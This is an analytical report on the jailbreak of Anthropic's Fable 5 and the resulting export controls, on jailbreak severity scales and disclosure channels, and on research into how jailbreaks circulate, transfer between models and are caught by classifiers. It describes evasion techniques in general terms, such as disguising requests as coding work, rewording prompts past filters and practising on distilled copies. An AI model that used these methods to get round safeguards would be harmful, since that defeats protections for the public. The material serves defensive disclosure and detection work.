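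Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the new model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

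Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, Tom's Hardware reported. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the government gave no sign that it saw Fable 5 as a national security threat until it issued a warning with a 90-minute deadline.

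At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals, including those it employed, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the department kept the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments, which included telling the government about malicious activity.

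Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which covers jailbreaks, so Amazon had a confidential way to send Anthropic the report. It is unclear whether Amazon did so before calling the government. Amazon told Axios only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so rivalry is not an obvious explanation for the call.

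The government may have had other reasons to act. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes a broader worry about who might obtain the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments. Without a published evaluation, outsiders can't tell how much the jailbreak contributed. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had played a part.

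### What Amazon's researchers found

The most detailed outside description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one kind of request but accepted another that looked like ordinary programming work. The researchers then worked by hand to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

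Moussouris considers this the everyday work of defenders, who find a flaw, fix it and check the fix. She does not consider it a bypass, and she believes that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at repairing software. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The letter shows how much defenders wanted the model back, but it adds little evidence about the jailbreak because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her colleagues had not yet read the report.

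In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic described a narrow technique that had found a few minor, previously known flaws. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in the company's own tests, several less capable models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

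These tests are good evidence that the particular results in the report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find, so their results don't show how much more Fable 5 might do with the same technique on harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Testing that claim convincingly would require trying the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't, then publishing how often Fable 5 found them.

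The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the flaws. In its description of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists developing exploits as a high-risk activity that it expects to block, but treats finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. By these categories, the jailbreak seems to have produced at least one thing the safeguards should have stopped, even if a free model would have written it too.

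The administration's public case rested more on who had reported the jailbreak than on what the jailbreak did. Officials called the source a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS, writing before the controls ended, described the severity as contested and did not take a side. It blamed the lack of a standing process for reproducing a reported jailbreak, testing it on other companies' models and judging the danger. Such a process could have checked Anthropic's main claim before the government acted, since comparing the models required only the report and access to the other companies' models.

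CNAS also notes that jailbreaks of Fable 5 were to be expected. According to Anthropic's documentation for the model, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. 0DIN, a bounty programme that collects jailbreaks of many AI systems, claims it already had 11 for Fable 5 when the news of Amazon's jailbreak broke. Without some measure of severity, these figures are little help in judging danger. Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

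### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

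The 99% figure comes from Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CAISI verified it, but Anthropic's announcement says more generally that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The figure also covers only the reported technique, so an attacker who disguised the request differently might do much better.

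If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The blocked attempts would leave a conspicuous trail, which is one reason Anthropic combines classifiers with monitoring. It requires 30-day retention of Fable 5 customer data so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Because the Amazon report appeared within days of the release, Anthropic could have searched all the data since launch for earlier uses of the technique. It did not mention the result of such a search in either of its statements.

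Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. Fable 5 already had an unusually wide "safety margin", meaning its classifiers were set to block many probably innocent requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak fell within this margin because it got past the classifier but reached only work that was unlikely to do harm.

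Moussouris had predicted that a repair would hurt defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and now get a weaker model whenever their work triggers the classifier, while attackers can use foreign or open-weight models. Her argument is strongest for the Amazon technique, which gave attackers little they didn't already have. It would be weaker for a jailbreak that unlocked something no other model could do. Judging the repair would require knowing how many more harmless requests it blocks, which Anthropic could measure from its own traffic.

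After the Fable 5 case, a company that receives a jailbreak report from a rival may feel pressure to block the technique whether or not it is dangerous, because an unfixed jailbreak can now attract the government's attention. If several companies do this with every report they exchange, sharing could make all their models less useful to defenders. The companies would need a way to decide which jailbreaks to fix.

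### A common scale for severity

Anthropic proposed its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for this purpose, drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Staff score each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What staff assess | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
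| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

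Capability gain and ease of weaponisation measure different skills. An expert hacker who knows little about language models might benefit greatly from a jailbreak but be unable to make it work, while a jailbreak that anyone can use might produce only advice for beginners. Unreliable output also lowers the capability score, because the attacker needs the expertise to tell good answers from bad ones.

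The levels run from informational (0) through low, medium and high to critical (4), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. A company can use its discretion to raise the calculated level but not to lower it. It can still get a low level by giving low scores on the axes, especially on capability gain, where a zero ends the scoring.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would probably get that zero, because every model the company tested could do the same work. Log4Shell, the old software flaw in Anthropic's example, drops to level 0 for the same reason once every scanner can find it. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, which suggests the government was judging the model's full abilities while Anthropic was judging the results in one report. With a scale, both sides would have seen that they disagreed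 about the first axis and could test it, though the scale would not have settled the disagreement.

When several companies score jailbreaks by comparing them with existing tools, dangerous jailbreaks may go unrepaired. Suppose two companies' models can both find a dangerous class of flaw, and each model has a jailbreak. If each company counts the other's model as a tool attackers already have, both may score their own jailbreak at 0 and have little reason to repair it, even though the danger disappears only if both repair theirs. Companies could avoid this by comparing jailbreaks with what attackers can get without any jailbreak, and by giving a jailbreak that works on several models a single score for all of them.

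A shared scale would also help companies set priorities. A provider that received 50 jailbreaks in a week could start with those graded high or critical, and companies could agree to warn each other immediately about any jailbreak above a certain level. The recipient would still have to test each jailbreak on its own models. It would also have to keep the report confidential, because a leak would make the technique easier to obtain and so raise its score.

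The security newsletter Resilient Cyber draws further lessons from CVSS, which measures how bad a software flaw could be but not whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected system does. A US federal directive has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with a method that considers such facts. Resilient Cyber argues that a jailbreak scale will need similar context, since a jailbroken customer service bot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model that controls a company's servers.

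Anthropic mentions evidence of active use as a possible feature of the most severe jailbreaks, but none of the scale's four axes measures it. A provider that sees a criminal group using a moderately severe jailbreak may need to act sooner than one that receives a worse jailbreak from a researcher who has told nobody else. If the scale gave weight to active use, companies would also have a reason to tell each other about the groups behind the jailbreaks.

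Several rival schemes already exist. CNAS proposes four axes: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, whether it keeps working through long tasks, how dangerous the output is, and how many people can obtain it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. Resilient Cyber would prefer that a neutral body such as OWASP own the jailbreak scale, so that companies don't control the standard for judging their own models. Resilient Cyber's author helped found the OWASP project, but the concern is still reasonable.

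Anthropic's published version was still labeled "early draft" in late November. The closest thing to adoption is the framework the Frontier Model Forum released that month. The Forum's scores stop at three, while Anthropic's draft goes up to four on capability gain, so companies can't simply mix scores from the two. A scale for biological weapons would need different measures, because "existing tools" would mean textbooks and laboratory skill instead of software scanners.

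### Where an outsider can report a jailbreak

Grading helps only after a report reaches the right people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave examined the reporting channels of five developers in August 2026 and tried some of them:

| Developer | Route for reporting jailbreaks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
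| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty for universal jailbreaks | The same |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Open programme for Fable 5 | No payment |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No way to explain the method and no promise of action |
| Meta | None that they found | Vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | Bounty programme excludes problems with models |

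In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One unanswered email can't show how often the company ignores reports, and its staff may have read this one and acted without replying. But a researcher who hears nothing can't know whether it is safe to publish or whether other companies need a warning.

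Well-connected researchers can get developers' attention more easily. Gleave reports that developers listen to him but dispute how severe a jailbreak is and decide for themselves when to fix it. He knows unusually well how companies respond because FAR.AI works for OpenAI and other developers. That work also gives him an interest in the outcome, since an organisation that tests models may gain if developers have to take more notice of outside findings.

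Anthropic's bounty terms support much of the complaint about secrecy. The company's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a test version of the model and a set of harmful questions to try. They may tell others that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed.

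This creates a problem when the same jailbreak works on a second company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether participants in either company's bounty are allowed to warn the second company. Researchers therefore can't be sure they may share the reports that would be most useful to other providers.

The confidentiality agreement still lets Anthropic use, share or publish submissions for safety research and related purposes, which would seem to cover passing a jailbreak to other members of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum has said it helped notify other firms of jailbreaks that Anthropic found, but it has not said whether any came from the bounty. Anthropic chooses whether to share jailbreaks this way, and SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum.

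Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is much more open. The company launched it on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, when Fable 5 returned. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic has also promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

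Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cybersecurity programme just after the government had shut Fable 5 down over a cyber jailbreak. The timing fits their explanation, but the subject of the jailbreaks may matter too. Defenders can use details of a software flaw to repair it, whereas few people can use instructions for a biological weapon to protect anyone. The programme also doesn't pay, which could limit what it receives, since some people would rather sell a jailbreak on the black market.

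Anthropic also accepts jailbreak reports by email, a route that Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not mention. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, the company invites these reports even though it excludes tests of models from the policy's scope. A researcher outside the bounties can therefore still report a weapons jailbreak to Anthropic. The company also asks anyone who finds a flaw that affects several AI services to report it to each company. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow the policy's rules, but it is unclear whether that promise covers someone who tested a model, since such tests are out of scope.

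### Why companies keep reports confidential

The best reason for secrecy is that a working jailbreak is dangerous until the provider fixes it. A researcher who posts one on social media makes it available to every attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret. They object to terms that also prevent a researcher from giving a general description of a fixed problem, or from telling a government or another affected company.

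Keeping a jailbreak secret may still be useful after a company fixes it, because a reworded version could get past the new safeguard, and the same idea may work on models whose developers haven't fixed the problem. If a company published its bounty's test questions, it could no longer use them to compare later jailbreaks fairly. These are reasons to keep some details secret for a long time, but they don't explain why a researcher shouldn't be able to tell another provider that its model is vulnerable.

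Google gives a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its vulnerability programme. It argues that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so they don't suit a system built for individual software bugs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's experience supports both sides, since it trained a classifier against the Amazon technique within weeks but still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. Even if Google is right about fixes, it could accept detailed reports and use them to look for attackers in its logs.

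Companies may also avoid acknowledging reports because they fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers could later help someone prove negligence. This motive is plausible, but no direct evidence shows that it explains any particular silence, and outsiders could not distinguish it from a neglected inbox.

### The clearinghouse proposal

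Software companies faced similar disputes decades ago and settled on coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher first tells the affected companies about a flaw and publishes only after they have had a set time to fix it. When a flaw affects many companies, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has done this work since 1988. CERT/CC receives the report, works with the affected companies on repairs and then publishes an advisory, so no one company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

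Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. A researcher would submit a report once, after an identity check. Specialists would grade it on a common scale, and the clearinghouse would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It could also host shared datasets for training classifiers. After the agreed period, the researcher could publish with credit and receive a reward paid for by the developers. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long fixes took.

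The clearinghouse would mainly help providers recognise campaigns sooner. A company might learn of a technique from a researcher who had tested only a competitor's model, and could watch for it before any attacker tried it on the company's own model. The clearinghouse would not supply account details or internet addresses, because researchers rarely have them, so it would complement exchanges between providers rather than replace them.

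Longpre and Appel (2025) had made a similar proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, calling for standardised reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to coordinate between companies. On 1 July 2026, a coalition that included Longpre and researchers from MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon released FLARE-AI, a free tool that lets anyone report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system and sends the report to everyone who needs it. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI*, draws on a study of 12 existing reporting systems and advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. It found that people reporting a flaw had to fill in a separate form for each company, and that recipients rarely shared reports with each other.

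FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, where specialists review them and, if necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected developers. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC can also give a flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability. Companies given the same number would know they were discussing the same problem. However, FLARE-AI can't require SpaceXAI or anyone else to read its reports. At launch, the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

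The comparison with CERT/CC is weakest for repairs. A software company can usually fix a particular flaw and send customers an update, so the secrecy period has a natural end. A jailbreak may return in another form after the provider blocks the reported version. If the clearinghouse publishes the method at that point, attackers learn where to look for variants, but if it waits for a complete repair, it may never publish. Developers of open-weight models face a worse problem because they can't recall downloaded copies. Publishing a general description without the prompts would reduce the risk, though a skilled attacker might need only the description.

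A clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks for many models, including some that companies had not yet fixed. Anyone who stole it could attack every participating company. CERT/CC faces a comparable risk with unpatched software flaws, but staff who grade weapons jailbreaks would also have to handle dangerous answers and know enough biology or chemistry to check them. The clearinghouse could limit the damage from a theft by deleting prompts after a fix, or by sending full details only to companies whose models had failed a test.

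The Fable 5 case shows another problem with telling governments and developers at the same time. Anthropic lost its newest products within a day of Amazon's call, before anyone had agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. If companies expect another report to have the same result, they may dispute every grade or refuse to take part, and researchers may hesitate to submit work that defenders consider harmless. The clearinghouse could reproduce a jailbreak and test it on several models before alerting the government, unless attackers were already using it to cause serious harm. That would delay most warnings by perhaps a few days. Officials might not accept the delay, since in June they gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

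## Experiments on recognising known jailbreaks

A jailbreak report helps a second provider only if attackers are likely to try the same method on its model and the provider can learn to recognise it. Researchers have studied both conditions by collecting jailbreaks from public forums, running them on many models and training classifiers on them. Public jailbreaks often circulate for months, and a classifier can learn to block a method from very few examples. But attackers can get past some safeguards by changing a few words, and a classifier may miss a method that is new to it.

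### How long jailbreaks circulate

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives detailed evidence on prompt reuse in ChatGPT's first year. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites and in public datasets from December 2022 to December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. To find copies, they measured how many single-character edits it would take to turn one prompt into another, then sorted the most similar prompts into 131 groups.

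About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. These small groups appeared in two places and lasted 42 days on average, while the larger groups appeared in seven places and lasted 208 days. A warning that took six weeks to reach another provider would therefore come too late for the average small group but leave more than five months to act on the average large one. However, these dates only show when people posted the prompts, and attackers may keep using a prompt long after it was last posted.

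Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 accounts kept refining and posting them for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard. This is only one user, but a warning from OpenAI could have helped Google prepare for the same methods.

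Shen and colleagues also found that jailbreaks reached prompt websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One group of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The people sharing these prompts had asked others not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. A provider watching only public sites would have learned of them months late, but a competitor under attack could have warned it sooner.

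Newer evidence on copying is more limited. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) gathered 312 usable prompts from online communities between January and May 2025. Removing prompts that were close in meaning to another left 198, so more than a third were near-copies. Because the study took a single snapshot, it can't show how long the copies lasted.

Many shared jailbreaks would not be worth passing on to other providers. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) filtered 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from the dataset that Shen's team built and kept only about 900 as general-purpose. Many of the others were long role-playing scenarios meant to produce one kind of explicit content. Forwarding everything labelled "jailbreak" would create the noise that the Frontier Model Forum wants to avoid.

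All of these prompts come from places that researchers could search or join. An organised group that keeps its jailbreak private may be able to use it longer, because nobody reports it. Providers can find public jailbreaks without each other's help, so sharing would probably help most with private ones, which these studies cover least.

### Whether a jailbreak works on another model

In 2023, the best jailbreaks often worked on several models. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 main groups and found five that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest of these had been online for over 240 days, so publicity alone did not guarantee a quick fix. On Google's PaLM 2 and three open models, the most effective prompts succeeded more than 90% of the time, although people had written them for ChatGPT. But the test was fairly easy to pass, because the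 models often answered some of the questions, such as requests for legal or financial advice, without a jailbreak.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what makes a jailbreak that works on one model also work on another. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a separate model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was.

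A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores. Its success is the highest of the ten, because an attacker needs only one good answer. If two answers score 0.9 and the other eight score 0, the strength is 0.18 but the success is 0.9. Angell and colleagues counted a jailbreak as working on the second model if its success there was at least 0.5, then tested how well its strength on the first model predicted whether it would work on the second.

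They also measured how similarly two models represent text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed its neighbours, the 100 other prompts closest to it in each model's internal representation. The similarity between two models is the number of neighbours on both models' lists divided by the number on either list. If the two lists for each prompt share 60 neighbours, they contain 140 different prompts in total, so the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43.

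A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. Some dissimilar models also shared weaknesses, but no very similar pair showed weak transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was strongest among models with at least 14 billion parameters. These results help predict which jailbreaks will transfer, but they do not measure what proportion do.

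A provider could make its reports more useful by stating how often each jailbreak worked, for example in nine attempts out of ten. A recipient that gets hundreds of reports at once could start with the jailbreaks that worked most often, from the companies whose models most resemble its own.

Distillation can make jailbreaks transfer more easily. For three pairs of models, Angell and colleagues trained one model on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one pair, the similarity between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks developed on the copy worked better on the original than those developed on the same model before this training. An attacker could therefore practise on a distilled copy, where the original developer can't see the attempts. This is a reason to share information about distillation even if the copy itself is not dangerous. The largest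 model tested had only 27 billion parameters, however, and the effect may differ for the biggest commercial models.

Jailbreaks may transfer less well between closed commercial models. Gasmi and colleagues tried their 198 prompts, each reworded or disguised in 71 ways, on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. About 2% of attempts succeeded, from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. That is still an average of about 280 working combinations of prompt and disguise per model. But only 17% of the disguises worked more than 2% of the time on both companies' models.

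Success rates also varied with the source of the jailbreak. Prompts from Discord, which relied more on emotional pressure, succeeded in 3.9% of attempts on Anthropic's models and 1.6% on OpenAI's. Prompts from GitHub, which were mostly technical tricks, succeeded more often on OpenAI's models. The same feed could therefore be more useful to one provider than to another.

The study is weak evidence, however. The paper describes the 17% as a share of disguises in one place and a share of successful prompts in another. It also gives success rates of 11% and 17% for its two risk groups, without explaining how these fit with the overall rate of 2%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models, which may share more or fewer weaknesses.

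Some attacks that circulate hardly work on any model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies a related kind of attack, instructions hidden in web pages for AI systems to follow. They worked in 50 of 1,200 trials on small models and 5 of 800 on closed commercial ones. Results for jailbreaks may differ, but a provider that receives a long list of attacks has good reason to test a sample before building a detector.

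### Learning from a few examples

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested whether a provider could block a whole jailbreak method after seeing it once. They used jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model summarises the strategy of one successful jailbreak and then tries to adapt it to other harmful requests. The model made 1,000 attempts for each of six methods, and Peng and colleagues trained a classifier on the results together with ordinary prompts. Anthropic, where Peng worked, later applied jailbreak proliferation to its ASL-3 safeguards.

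The researchers then tried new prompts that used either the same methods or altered versions, such as a method with an extra layer of disguise. Given one example of each original method, the classifier cut the rate of successful attacks by 99.6% for the original methods and 93.6% for the altered ones, on average across three models.

When the researchers trained the classifier only on the original examples, repeated many times, 12% of attacks in the combined tests still succeeded. With 1,000 attempts at variations for each method, about 1.3% did. A recipient can write these variations itself, so the sender may need to share only one working example.

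Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules from the same material. The rules worked well against the original methods but noticeably worse against the altered ones. A provider that shares only its detection rule may therefore give the recipient less lasting protection than one that shares the jailbreak. The rule is safer to send, though, because an attacker who obtains it doesn't automatically get a working prompt.

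The trained classifier blocked few additional ordinary conversations. Anthropic's later test found a clearer increase in wrongly blocked requests, but it used difficult biology questions that look more like attacks.

The experiment favoured the defence in some ways. Peng and colleagues assumed that a provider could recognise a successful jailbreak after it had happened. They also chose the altered versions themselves, whereas a real attacker could keep changing a prompt until it got past the new classifier.

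Piet and colleagues tested a classifier over a longer period. They combined 19,650 ordinary prompts with about 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023, trained the classifier on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

They then retrained the classifier every week. In one version it learned from its own judgements of the latest prompts, and in another it learned from correct labels supplied by people. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught when the classifier wrongly flags three in every 1,000 harmless prompts:

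| Retraining | Starting with one month of labelled data | Starting with one week |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Weekly, using its own labels | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Weekly, using correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With a month of labelled data to start from, the classifier kept up without outside help. This weakens the case for sharing, because a provider with plenty of traffic may be able to follow gradual changes by itself. When the classifier started with only a week of data, retraining on its own labels helped much less, and doing so every two months brought no improvement. Using correct labels almost closed the gap, so a small or new provider could benefit if a larger one shared labelled examples.

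The data probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were simulated daily samples drawn from only 76 real ones, using votes on a jailbreak website to estimate which ones people would have used. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

The classifier was much worse at handling sudden changes in attacks. It was tested on two automated kinds of attack that were absent from its training data. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

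A second detector, which checks what a prompt does instead of how it is worded, caught 51% and 79%. When a model gives a harmful answer, this detector removes the request from the prompt and attaches the remaining, reusable part to ten other harmful requests. It flags the prompt as a jailbreak if the model then produces at least five different kinds of harmful answer.

This detector can find a jailbreak only after the jailbreak has succeeded against a model. If providers share what they find, then once a jailbreak succeeds at one of them, the others can train their classifiers before it reaches them. Outside information would probably help a provider most at that stage, because its own traffic has no examples to learn from yet.

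### How quickly attackers adapt

An update to ChatGPT in November 2023 stopped most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected. Of the 55 they tested, 71% now worked less than 10% of the time. The researchers then reworded the most effective ones:

| Words changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| 1% | 51.7% |
| 5% | 77.8% |
| 10% | 85.7% |

Ten percent of an average-length jailbreak is roughly 40 words, which a language model can replace in seconds. The test shows how little an attacker has to change, but it doesn't measure how soon real attackers make such changes, because the researchers did the rewording.

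The evidence on how quickly people adapt jailbreaks to new safeguards is weaker. Shen's team found that jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months in which OpenAI released more capable versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. This suggests some people responded within weeks, though other changes could explain the longer prompts. Gasmi and colleagues write that new variants often appear within days of a fix, but they did not track this.

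Attackers also abandon methods. The oldest large group of jailbreaks stopped spreading after October 2023, about nine months after it appeared. Shen and colleagues think OpenAI's repeated fixes may be the reason. If so, although no single fix is enough, blocking each new version can eventually make a method too much trouble to revive.

### The case against matching known attacks

One objection to sharing known jailbreaks is that the recipient will always be defending against outdated attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a result that gives this some support. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

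A short list of techniques can produce many jailbreaks. With ten techniques, there are 175 ways to choose one, two or three of them, before counting differences in wording. A provider would make slow progress if it blocked each combination only after someone reported it. It would do better to test combinations itself and train its classifier on those that work.

The same result shows that information alone is not enough to prevent jailbreaks. All four developers could have read about the techniques, yet two of their models were still vulnerable to many combinations of them. Sending those two companies another description of the techniques might have achieved little. The essay gives only the main result, so it is unclear whether the same jailbreaks worked on both models. If they did, each company could have used the other's reports directly.

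The objection is stronger against exact matching than against a classifier trained on variations, since the one in Peng's experiment still blocked most altered attacks. Many attackers may not adapt, because they copy jailbreaks from public sites and lack the skill to fix them. Blocking those copies would leave investigators with fewer cases and more time for the skilled groups.

Exact matching is also useful for searching a provider's past logs, because attackers cannot change prompts they have already sent. A provider that receives the text of a private jailbreak from another company can use it to find the accounts that used it, even after the jailbreak has stopped working, as long as the group used much the same text at both companies.

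### What providers need to share

None of these experiments involved two providers exchanging data. The researchers held all the prompts in one place and could start training at once, whereas a company would first have to notice the jailbreak, verify it and get permission to share it. Results in practice would probably be worse, especially against attackers who change their methods in the meantime.

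The exact prompt is enough to search old logs and to block people who copy a public jailbreak word for word. If a group rewrites its prompts, the recipient needs at least one working example to build variations from. A description of the method would also help the recipient check that the variations still use the same idea.

A provider with little traffic of its own may need a larger set of labelled examples, including harmless ones. Shen and colleagues found that many jailbreaks closely resemble ordinary prompts that ask a model to play a character, so a classifier trained only on jailbreaks could learn to block games and fiction.

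Sharing a finished detector may be a poor substitute for sharing the data. In tests by Piet and colleagues, with both detectors set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, Meta's ready-made PromptGuard missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, while the classifier they retrained weekly missed 0.2%. PromptGuard is a much smaller model, so training data does not explain the whole difference.

Sharing a jailbreak's prompt or method helps little if the jailbreak fails on the recipient's model, or if the attackers' next method is unlike any that a provider has seen. Peng and colleagues note that rapid response suits misuse in which each failure does limited harm, because the provider can repair the safeguard before the harm builds up. If a single answer could cause a disaster, the first company to see the jailbreak may learn about it too late, though a quick warning could still protect other companies.

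## What older sharing programmes have measured

Companies in other fields have shared threat data for years, and researchers and auditors have measured some of the results. They found problems that a new exchange is likely to meet, though they didn't study AI providers. Feeds of malicious addresses and files overlap very little, warnings often come late, and a programme can depend on one contributor.

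### How little feeds overlap

Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of malware hashes. From December 2017 to July 2018 they collected data hourly from public blocklists, paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of organisations shared threat data. They sorted the address feeds by purpose so that they compared spam feeds with other spam feeds, not with lists of infected computers.

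Most indicators appeared in only one feed. The share was 73% for addresses that scan the internet for vulnerable computers, 88% for addresses that try to guess passwords, and over 97% in the other four categories. The largest hash feed, from ThreatExchange, had about 944,000 hashes, almost none of which appeared in the other seven hash feeds. Data from 2016 showed much the same pattern.

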